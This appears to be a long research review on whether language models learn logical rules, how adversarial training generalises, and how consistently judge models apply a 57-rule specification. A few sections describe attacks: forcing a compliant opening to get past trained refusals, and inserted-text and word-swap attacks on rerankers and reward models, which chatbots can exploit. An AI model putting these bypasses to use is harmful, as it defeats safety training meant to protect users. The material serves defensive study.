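| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

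Forward chaining would score 100% on every test. BERT came close whenever the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, but it did badly on deeper problems from a different generator. When BERT was trained on both samples, it failed on the altered sample instead.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT hadn't learned to reason. The evidence strongly supports this for deep problems but is mixed for shallow ones. The version trained on the rules-first sample stayed above 99% accuracy on the answers-first sample up to depth 2, so it may have learned something like the first two rounds of forward chaining. The version trained on the answers-first sample can't have learned even that, since its accuracy on the rules-first sample had already fallen to 66.9% at depth 1.

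### Clues in the number of rules

BERT could score so well on familiar samples because a problem's general appearance reveals a lot about the answer. Zhang and colleagues call such clues statistical features. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so queries are more likely to be true in problems with more rules. In the rules-first sample, the query was true in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

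The relation between the number of rules and the answer follows from the logic itself, unlike the accidental patterns in crowd workers' sentences, which more careful data collection could avoid. The relation appeared in every sample that Zhang and colleagues examined, but its exact form depends on how the problems are generated, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes on a sample generated differently.

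To check that BERT relied on the number of rules as a clue, the researchers built a balanced version of the rules-first sample, in which half the queries were true for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original BERT scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5% on the unbalanced ones. They then trained a new BERT on the balanced sample. It scored 68.1% on the answers-first sample at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original. Removing the clue helped, but the new model still got almost a third of these problems wrong.

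Other clues remained. The number of facts is one, and the average length of the rules is another, since a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Clues also become stronger in combination, and this makes them expensive to remove. Suppose the query is true in a share $p$ of the problems with some feature. To balance them, one has to discard true cases until they are no more numerous than the false ones, which leaves a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the problems. To end up with as many as before, one must therefore generate

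$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. These are the figures for one combination in the rules-first sample:

| Problems with... | Query true | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | about 5 times as many |
| 15 facts and an average length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, an average length of about 2.7, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times |

Other combinations are probably even less balanced, and nobody could list all the possible features. Balancing just the number of rules, and only up to 80, required generating 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000.

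### Hard problems and easy ones

One way to weaken such clues is to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) did this in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, using satisfiability, the question of whether a set of statements can all be true together. Satisfiability also covers the earlier task, because a conclusion follows from the premises exactly when the premises and the conclusion's denial cannot all be true together.

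Some of the problems have rules about ingredients, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". Some choice of ingredients nearly always satisfies every rule when there are few rules relative to the number of ingredients, and rarely does when there are many. In a narrow range between these extremes, about half the problems are satisfiable. Counting the rules in that range does little to predict whether a problem is satisfiable, and the problems tend to be hard for conventional solvers too.

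RuleTaker's problems were very easy by this standard. Z3, a conventional solver, could solve at least half of them without trial and error. Richardson and Sabharwal generated harder problems that used the same kinds of sentence and were about the same size. Models trained on the ordinary problems did much worse on these. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.6%, and that of T5, a larger model, fell from 97.5% to 57.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

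Training on hard problems worked much better. Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on problems with ten variables (here, ingredients) and tested it on problems with five to ten. It scored 86.4% on hard test problems after training on hard ones, compared with 78.7% after training on problems drawn from a wider range. Training on hard problems also helped slightly on easy ones (92.4% compared with 89.7%).

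But T5's accuracy still depended on the size of the problems. After training on problems with 5 to 12 variables, it averaged 93.4% on new problems of those sizes. It scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables, 61.4% on those with 40, and 51.8% on those with 50. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that such models are far from having learned a robust algorithm.

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, found that training on hard problems can even make a model worse at easy ones. They tested whether models could judge satisfiability, meaning whether a set of sentences can all be true together, using restricted kinds of English sentence such as "Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter". They measured the difficulty of contradictory sets by the length of the proof an automated theorem prover found. The table shows average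 accuracy for three models on sentences like the one quoted. Easy contradictions have proofs of at most 12 lines, and hard ones at least 42.

| Test problems | After training on easy contradictions | After training on hard contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | 90% | 86% |
| Easy contradictions | 99% | 33% |
| Hard contradictions | 70% | 99% |

The models trained on hard problems found almost every contradiction that took 42 lines to prove, but missed two thirds of those that took 12 or fewer. They can't have found the long ones simply by answering "contradiction" more often, because they also recognised 86% of the satisfiable problems. Schlegel and colleagues compare them to a bad student of logic who learns the proofs instead of the principles behind them.

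They also used a program to build problems around chains such as "All p are q, all q are s, some p are not s". RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links scored 96% on a test that included chains of up to ten links. It scored 54% on random problems with the same kinds of sentence, even though its training had covered every form of contradiction that can occur in them.

### New combinations of familiar operators

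These models had first been trained on ordinary English text, so the meanings they had learned for words might have interfered. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) avoided this by training small networks from scratch on formulas. The network reads a formula such as "not a, and (b or c)" and has to produce values that make it true, for example a = false and b = true. A standard transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, produced a correct answer for 94% of new formulas.

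They then trained seven more versions of each network, leaving one combination of operators out of each version's training data. For example, one version's data included "not" applied to every variable except b. Where they could, they replaced the excluded combination with an equivalent formula instead of deleting the example, so the correct answers in training stayed the same.

The results are more encouraging than those for BERT. In four of the seven cases, the transformer solved formulas with the missing combination almost as well as if it had trained on them. For instance, it could negate b and apply "if and only if" to negated formulas. This is a modest form of compositional generalisation, and the networks did it without special training for consistency.

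The three exceptions all involved "not" in front of another operator: "not (a and b)", "not (a or b)" and "not (exactly one of a and b)". When asked to make "not (a or b)" true, one transformer answered that a is true and b is false, which makes "a or b" true instead. Standard transformers often answered as if the "not" weren't there. Langedijk and colleagues infer that a transformer has to learn negation separately for each operator. Networks with other designs did better on two of the three, but none reliably solved "not (a or b)". The transformers' errors resemble the earlier result in which Llama 2 became consistent about implication but still ignored "not".

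### What has changed since BERT

BERT answers after a fixed number of layers. In the hand-built version, each layer performs one step of the proof, so the number of layers limits the depth of the problems it can solve. Newer language models can write down intermediate conclusions and read them back before answering, which removes this limit. Developers can also train these models on worked solutions, or reward them for reaching the right answer by whatever steps they find.

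Training on worked solutions carries over better to new material. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on logic problems with every step written out, and the models also did well on datasets they had not been trained on, including FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine logical ability. However, only 40.9% of the solutions from its fine-tuned Llama were valid at every step. That was still substantially better than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

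The content of the training problems also matters. In *Disentangling Logic* (2024), training on purely abstract problems transferred poorly, and larger models gained only marginally more from it. Training on problems with the same logic in concrete settings significantly improved general performance.

Reinforcement learning has produced the widest transfer. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles, and the model improved on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It also began to check its own work, though the puzzles contained no examples of this. The improvement in mathematics may come more from using existing knowledge carefully than from learning logical rules, since 5,000 puzzles can't have taught the model the mathematics.

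The choice of training problems is still crucial. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studied models that were rewarded only for correct final answers. The models learned to solve problems harder than any they had trained on if their training included simple ones, and failed entirely if it didn't. This is probably because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can be rewarded. When the training worked, the models seemed to follow a real procedure. On a version of the task in which each value depended on the one before, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back to its start and then calculated forwards.

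Models that write out their reasoning can still fail on simple logic when the problem is long. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, none among the strongest of 2026. Each problem was a list of statements of the form "A or B", and the model had to decide whether they could all be true at once. Conventional programs solve such problems quickly because each statement can be read as "if not A, then B". The list is contradictory only if these implications lead from some claim to its denial and from the denial back to the claim.

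With five statements, Qwen3-Next-80B recognised all the contradictions and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B recognised 92%. With 100 statements, these figures fell to 77% and 40%. Some of the other models' errors were answers that ran past the length limit, which Es-sebbani and colleagues counted as wrong.

When the statements could all be true, the models also had to give values that made them true. This showed that many correct verdicts were poorly founded. On one type of problem with 50 statements, GPT-OSS-120B answered "satisfiable" every time but gave values that worked only 8% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B answered "satisfiable" to 88% of the contradictory problems, so its high scores on satisfiable ones are weak evidence that it could tell the two apart.

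The models were also sensitive to changes that don't affect the answer. Shuffling the statements changed accuracy on every type of problem, usually for the worse. Adding a copy of the same 50 statements with new names made problems about as hard for the models as adding 50 different ones, and they rarely identified the repetition.

Accuracy changed little across six plain ways of phrasing the statements, such as assigning people to teams or switching lights on and off, but it fell by about 25 points when another language model rewrote each statement as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. Part of that drop could come from errors in the rewriting, although an automatic check approved 95% of the paragraphs at the first attempt. The models could extract the statements from the stories when explicitly asked, so they seem to struggle to do this while also solving the problem.

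## Why do gains from adversarial examples stay close to those examples?

In the SimpleLogic experiments, BERT solved problems from the generator it had trained on but failed on deep problems from a different one. An adversary also generates only some kinds of sentence, so a model trained against it may learn to handle those kinds without learning the rule behind them. Experiments since 2017 have repeatedly found this, though a few have found wider gains.

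### What zero loss leaves open

Training can penalise only the worst violation that the search finds. Write $R$ for everything the search can reach, which in 2018 meant captions and machine-written sentences after one round of small edits. If training brings the inconsistency loss to zero, then

$$p(\text{body}) \le p(\text{head}) \quad \text{for every set of sentences in } R$$

Two classifiers that agree on $R$ have the same inconsistency loss, even if one obeys the rule on all sentences and the other only on $R$. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, its earlier training and the labelled data. So gains can spread beyond $R$, but the loss doesn't ensure that they do.

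Even a search that reached every possible sentence wouldn't guarantee that the model understood contradiction, because a classifier can obey the rules just by comparing words. A simple version calculates the probability of contradiction from shared words alone, counting each distinct word once:

$$p(A \text{ contradicts } B) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of words in both sentences}}{\text{number of words in either sentence}}$$

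"The dog bit the man" and "The dog slept" contain five distinct words between them and share two, so the probability is 0.6. Swapping the sentences changes neither number, so the probability stays the same. This is true of every pair of sentences in the language, so the loss for rule 2, the symmetry of contradiction, is always zero, and no adversary can find a violation. But the classifier can't tell "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog", because they contain the same words.

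If an exception made the classifier always answer "contradiction" when the first sentence has more than 60 words, it would break rule 2 on many pairs of a long sentence and a short one. Photo captions are rarely that long, and one small edit adds at most a phrase, so the search might never find a violation.

The original classifier satisfies the rule on every input, even though it relies on shared words rather than on what the sentences mean. The classifier with the exception satisfies the rule only on inputs the search can reach. A wider search would expose the exception, but not the reliance on shared words, because that reliance never violates the rule. Correcting it takes labelled examples or further rules.

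DAM, one of the 2018 classifiers, had a similar limitation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that it has no access to word order. Adversarial regularisation greatly raised its scores on the 2018 test sets, but no training could teach it to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

### Learning the attack

Most experiments on how far the gains generalise trained models on labelled adversarial examples instead of using an inconsistency loss. One might expect these models to generalise better, because a label specifies the right answer and a consistency rule doesn't.

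Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked which quarterback had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean". Such sentences cut the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75% to 36%. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

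They then retrained a model called BiDAF on the original data plus adversarial versions of the same examples. They tested it on the original attack and on a modified one. The modified attack put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different false answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean.

| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after adversarial training |
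|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on adversarial examples raised the model's score by 35.6 points on the original attack but by 4.9 on the modified one. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers the original attack usually used.

They generated the added sentences once, before training, whereas adversarial regularisation keeps generating new examples as the model changes. Generating new sentences during training wouldn't have fixed this problem, because their program always put the added sentence last. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that training on much more varied added sentences produced more robust models.

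### What a quick recovery means

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) use this kind of retraining to diagnose why models fail. They take a model that does badly on a challenge dataset, train it briefly on a few examples from that dataset, and test it on both the challenge and the original task. If it does well on both, they infer that the original training data lacked such examples. If it still fails the challenge, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it gets worse at the original task, the two datasets conflict.

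"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tests the effect of extra training on altered sentence pairs from MultiNLI, using the models DAM and ESIM. One set adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair. This leaves the correct label unchanged but misleads models that associate "not" with contradiction. ESIM needed 100 of these examples to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost. On a set with misspelled words, the extra training barely helped.

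The quick recovery is hard to interpret because every test example ends with the same phrase. A hundred examples may be enough for a model to learn to ignore that phrase, but this wouldn't help it handle "not" in an ordinary sentence.

A quick recovery can be misleading, as the results on a set about numbers show. ESIM again caught up completely after 100 examples, which are very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on this set. For example, 35% of its pairs had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were neutral. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell substantially after training on this set.

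### Changing one property at a time

Inoculation tests a model on the same kind of examples it was trained on. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) instead changed one property at a time between the training and test examples. They used a BERT model already trained on MultiNLI.

One of their two topics was sentences with two objects, such as "I baked him a cake", which entails "I baked a cake for him". To make contradictions, they deleted the wrong object, so that a sentence about allies promising to lend Italy some land became one about allies promising to lend Italy itself. BERT at first answered "entailment" almost every time and recognised only 2% of the contradictions. After training on 4,000 examples, it recognised about 90%.

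This ability carried over well to verbs that were not in the new training examples, but less well to complicated sentences. On those, a model trained on simple sentences did worse than one trained on complicated ones.

The pattern was reversed for numbers, where the model had to learn, for instance, that if a table holds 3 apples, it holds more than 2. The model had little trouble with complicated sentences but did poorly on new numbers. When the training examples used only numbers from 30 to 49, accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 examples, and seemed to have levelled off.

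Rozen and colleagues suspect that the model mostly memorised which number in each pair was larger, which would have been feasible because 20 numbers form only 400 ordered pairs. When they mixed numbers from 2 to 999 in both the training and test sets, the model became nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, that result alone would have suggested that the model could learn the rule and had only lacked examples.

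McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test on a shortcut like the word-overlap classifier's, the assumption that a sentence entails anything made up of its own words. Their test set, HANS, has 30 sentence patterns, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 95% to 99% on the three groups of patterns where the shortcut works and 4% to 16% on the three where it fails. It was wrong every time the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor."

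They added 30,000 examples with the same 30 patterns but different sentences to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every group. To find out whether it had only memorised the patterns, they trained five more versions, each without six of the patterns, and tested each version on the six it had missed. These are some of the results:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Entailed? | MultiNLI only | With the other patterns |
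|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% | 100% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | no | 8% | 84% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | no | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | yes | 100% | 0% |
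| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | yes | 100% | 3% |

Some of the transfer is impressive, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn to rule out the broadest form of the shortcut. But while average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 withheld patterns where the shortcut fails, it fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 where it works. The average over all 30 therefore rose only from 55% to 64%, so much of the apparent progress came from answering "not entailed" more often. A likely explanation for the fourth row is that the training data still contained passive sentences like the one in the third row, from which the model may have learned that passive sentences never entail anything.

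McCoy and colleagues also tested the model trained on all 30 patterns on another team's comparison sentences, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". When the correct answer was "not entailed", accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. They attributed the smaller gain on long sentences to HANS consisting mostly of short ones.

### Abilities the model already has

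A few hundred examples can have wide effects if they teach a model to use something it has already learned. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compared two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT might not have learned the necessary grammar, or pretraining might have taught it to represent who does what to whom, but MultiNLI did not teach it that this matters for entailment. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

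They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each original sentence with its swapped version and labelled the pair "not entailed". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the roughly 300,000 training examples. The table shows accuracy on HANS patterns where the correct label is "not entailed".

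| Pattern | No added pairs | 405 added pairs | 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| With a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| With a clause such as "who the tourists saw" | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 45% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | 1% | 29% | 13% |

The added pairs contained only one kind of change, but accuracy rose sharply on three other constructions, which is good evidence for the second explanation. As a control, Min and colleagues tried sentences with shuffled words and random labels, and these had no such effect.

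The model again became less likely to answer "entailment". Its accuracy on word-overlap patterns fell from 96% to 77% when they were entailed but rose from 28% to 73% when they were not. The average rose from 62% to 75%, which is too large a gain to come from a change of bias alone. Over the whole of HANS, which also tests two related shortcuts that the added pairs didn't address, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%.

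BERT seems to lack knowledge of passives. Accuracy on the passive pattern stayed at 1% even with 1,215 added pairs that turned active sentences into passives, so the swapped pairs helped more with passives than the passive examples did. Min and colleagues think BERT would need far more examples to learn this construction.

DAM, which ignores word order, is the extreme case. After training on the same 30,000 HANS-like examples that brought BERT and ESIM to 100%, it scored 26% on the word-overlap patterns where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

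### Variety and repeated rounds

Small edits to existing examples may not be varied enough. In an earlier project, crowd workers edited 1,700 SNLI pairs as little as possible to make a different label correct, which produced a set of 8,300 pairs. These close comparisons were meant to show a model which differences matter. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on this set, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone.

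Models trained on the edited set did better on MultiNLI than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did worse than both on the test with "and false is not true". Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. The edited set was also less varied than the ordinary one, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200.

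The crowd workers weren't trying to fool a model, so this doesn't test an adversary directly. But their edits were much like those of the 2018 search, which changed one word or phrase at a time. That kind of adversary also produces many examples from each original, so the examples vary little.

The best evidence that adversarial examples can bring wider gains comes from an experiment in which the adversaries were people. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, chose ten paragraphs from old books and asked crowd workers to write sentences that each paragraph either did or didn't entail. They collected 550 sentences a day for 20 days, under three conditions:

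- The workers wrote without a model.
- The workers saw a model's answer to each sentence and earned a bonus for fooling it. The model stayed the same throughout.
- The workers did the same, but the researchers retrained the model on all the sentences so far after each round.

Other workers checked the labels. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on nearly 1,000 sentences that experts had written about the same paragraphs without using a model. Testing on these sentences avoids the selection effect that inflated the gains in 2018.

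For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model were the most useful. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third collection made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first, even though the third collection had about 10% fewer examples left after the label checks. It also did significantly better than the model trained on the second collection. The second and third collections differed only in whether the model kept changing, so the repeated updates must have helped. This may explain why an earlier single-round experiment found gains only on adversarial tests.

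Wallace and colleagues found that the third collection had more varied words and grammar than the first, and fewer accidental clues to the label. As the model improved, workers had to find new ways to fool it, and its error rate on their sentences fell.

Adversarial regularisation also updates its adversary, and far more often than 20 times. But its adversary is a program that can make only three kinds of edit, whereas a person can switch from a trick about numbers to one about family relations. The number of rounds therefore probably matters less than whether the adversary can invent new kinds of example. The 20-round result is also limited because the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training, so it shows that the gains extended to new sentences about those paragraphs but not that they would extend to new material.

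### Attacks that edit and attacks that insert

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured transfer between attacks on models that score texts. Search engines use these models to rank passages, and developers use them as reward models to score a chatbot's replies during training. An attacker tries to give a text a higher score than it deserves by editing its words or inserting new text. Success is easy to define here because no one has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

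The table covers rerankers, which sort search results. For the two editing attacks, it gives the average number of steps needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps. More steps mean a more robust model. The last column gives the share of cases in which adding an unrelated sentence to a highly relevant passage raised its score.

| Training against | Random typing errors and word changes | Targeted word swaps | Inserted sentences |
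|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 steps | 62 steps | 21.1% |
| Typing errors and word changes | 270 steps | 106 steps | 23.0% |
| Targeted word swaps | 202 steps | 178 steps | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 steps | 52 steps | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 steps | 55 steps | 21.1% |
| Everything except paraphrases | 273 steps | 151 steps | 0.3% |

Training against one kind of edit helped against the other, but not against insertions. Training against insertions almost eliminated successful insertion attacks but made the model slightly easier to fool with edits. The paraphrase method penalises different scores for a text and its paraphrase, which makes it the closest to a consistency loss, but it gave almost no protection.

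Reward models behaved differently from the rerankers. Training them against insertions raised the number of steps needed for targeted word swaps from 94 to 142. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the reward models were also larger and had trained on different data.

Combining the methods gave the best protection overall, mainly because the model trained on each kind of attack, but it didn't make any model secure. With up to 512 steps, targeted swaps still succeeded in 94.5% of cases against the reranker trained with the combined methods and in 64.7% against the reward model trained the same way.

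The combined reward model also brought a modest gain against an adversary not used in its training. A chatbot that learns from a reward model is in effect searching for replies that score higher than they deserve. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with an ordinary reward model and with the combined one, then used another language model to compare their replies. In one setting, it rated the chatbot trained with the combined reward model better in 46.3% of comparisons and the other better in 42.6%, with ties in the rest.

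### Refusing only at the start

Developers also use adversarial training to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. They search for altered requests that the model wrongly answers, and train it to give a standard refusal instead. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found that a model trained this way may learn only how to begin a refusal. They forced a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model trained this way to start its answers with the first few words of a compliant reply. It then refused much less often, and either went on complying or produced broken text.

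A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on what it has written so far. Training on a fixed refusal adjusts only the probabilities of the words in that refusal, each given the words before it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that such a loss does not determine what the model does after other openings. For a compliant opening that training never visits, two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers and refuses while the other never does. When the two models answer from scratch, their refusal rates differ by no more than the probability of reaching that opening. If they reach it once in 1,000 answers, these rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an ordinary safety test would hardly distinguish the models.

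This argument is the same as the one about $R$, with openings in place of sentence pairs. The proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, those predictions depend on shared parameters, so training on one opening may well affect predictions after others. Because the theorem covers only what the loss determines, experiments are needed to find out how a real network behaves.

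Their remedy is to train the model on answers that it writes itself:

1. Search for altered requests that get past the current model.
2. Let the model write its own answers to them, and keep the harmful ones.
3. Give a frozen copy of the same model the original, unaltered request, which it would normally refuse. At each word of the harmful answer, calculate which words the copy would consider likely next.
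4. Train the model to match the copy's probabilities.

The model receives corrections partway through its own harmful answers. It also trains on harmless requests to keep its ordinary behaviour stable. After this training, Qwen refused or deflected more often than before at every tested length of forced opening. Attacks also succeeded less often on both models tested, though the models still refused some harmless requests.

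The method extends training to cases that the fixed refusals didn't cover, and it relies on the model's existing ability to refuse the plain request. If the copy complies with that request, there is no refusal to learn from, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues leave such requests out of the training.

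## Can a model be trained to apply a long written ruleset consistently?

A model that judges replies against OpenAI's specification is given the rules as text and has to apply dozens of them at once, whereas the sentence classifiers of 2018 were trained to obey five rules they were never shown. Liao and colleagues have such a model judge the same reply against the whole ruleset and against each rule alone. The verdict on the whole ruleset should match the most serious verdict on any single rule, and the inconsistency rate is the share of scenarios in which it doesn't.

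### 57 rules and six judges

The researchers reduced the specification to 57 one-line rules, such as "Be warm", "Use Markdown with LaTeX extensions" and "Do not encourage self-harm". Each of their 500 scenarios is a user's message with an AI's reply. About a third come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, a third from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour, and a third from an earlier stress test of model specifications. Six models judged every scenario five times.

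The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios when given two randomly chosen rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. The table shows the rates for the full ruleset under three prompts. The first asks whether the reply violates the ruleset, the second tells the judge to check every rule before answering, and the third makes it write a verdict on every rule first.

| Judge | Simple question | Told to check each rule | Must write each verdict |
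|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Writing out every verdict helped three of the judges, made two worse and made no difference for Gemma, so careful prompting isn't a reliable fix.

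Depending on the judge, verdicts on 37 to 45 of the 57 rules shifted significantly when the other rules were present, and nearly all of these errors were towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on low-stakes style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges also became more lenient about the rule that an AI should pursue no objectives other than those it was given.

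### Where the two verdicts part

The judges combine verdicts well enough, but they reach different verdicts on the same rule depending on whether they see it alone or with the others. The third prompt lets the researchers check this because it asks for a verdict on each of the 57 rules and an overall verdict in the same answer. Within a single answer, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the verdicts on individual rules. The disagreement appears only when the researchers compare the overall verdict with verdicts from separate calls, in which the judge sees one rule at a time.

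A parent had asked about melatonin for a 10-year-old, and Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the reply against the rules. Given only the rule against regulated advice, it flagged the reply for including specific doses and a personal recommendation. When it was given all 57 rules, it considered the same point, noted "maybe a minor concern" about a missing disclaimer, and concluded that nothing was seriously wrong. It reached that conclusion before going through the list and marking most rules "no".

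GPT-OSS-120B judged a reply to a woman whose drunk husband was driving them home. She was "a bit buzzed" herself, and the reply told her to drive instead. When the model was shown only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it discussed at length whether she might be over the legal limit and found a violation. When it was shown all the rules, it wrote two short sentences about this one and concluded that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

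Both cases look like hurried reading. Human markers have a related weakness, the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for each quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to have models judge one criterion at a time.

However, a judge that sees a single rule may also find violations too readily. One reply suggested several ways for a user who felt unreal to confirm that they had a body, including gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush. Gemma-4-31B, shown only the rule about preventing imminent harm, argued both sides at length and then judged the reply a violation, which many people would dispute.

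Small errors of this kind add up quickly, because one "yes" is enough to condemn the whole reply. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its single-rule calls, independently for each rule, and never makes this mistake when it sees the whole list. The chance of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.98^{2} \approx 4\% \text{ with 2 rules} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\% \text{ with 57}$$

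This is close to the growth the researchers measured. They tested whether random variation could explain it by replacing each verdict with the median of five, and the inconsistency rate hardly changed. But taking the median wouldn't correct a judge that is systematically too strict about a rule it sees alone. Nobody has labelled the 500 scenarios with correct verdicts, so we can't tell from the inconsistency rate how often the lenient verdict was wrong.

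### Should the other rules change the verdict?

A lawyer might say that the verdict under one rule needn't match the verdict under the whole ruleset. American courts recognise a whole-text canon, by which a text should be read as a whole, and a harmonious-reading canon, by which its provisions should be read as compatible. The 57 rules need this kind of reading, since one asks for thoroughness and another for concision. A long answer to a complicated question may break "Be concise and conversational" taken alone and still be what the whole ruleset requires. A judge model that gives both verdicts is counted as inconsistent, even though both may be correct.

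Liao and colleagues accept that rules interact, but argue that the law handles these interactions openly, in the text of a statute or through a known ranking, as when the US Constitution places federal law above state law. A judge model weighs rules against each other as it reasons, and the people who wrote the rules neither see nor control this weighing. A rule they meant as absolute can become one consideration among many. Liao and colleagues want designers to state which rules give way to which.

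That is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't establish that the lenient verdicts are mistaken. An experiment with ranked rules provides stronger evidence. OpenAI's original specification has five levels of authority, and no user or developer can override the 20 rules at the top, or "root", level. When the researchers included the levels in the prompt, three judges became more consistent, two became less consistent and one didn't change. The researchers then allowed the judges to overlook violations of lower-ranking rules, and counted an overall verdict as inconsistent only if it missed a root-level violation or reported a violation that no single-rule verdict supported. All six judges were still inconsistent in more than 20% of scenarios. Harmonious reading can't easily justify those cases, though two root rules can conflict, and the single-rule verdicts may be too strict.

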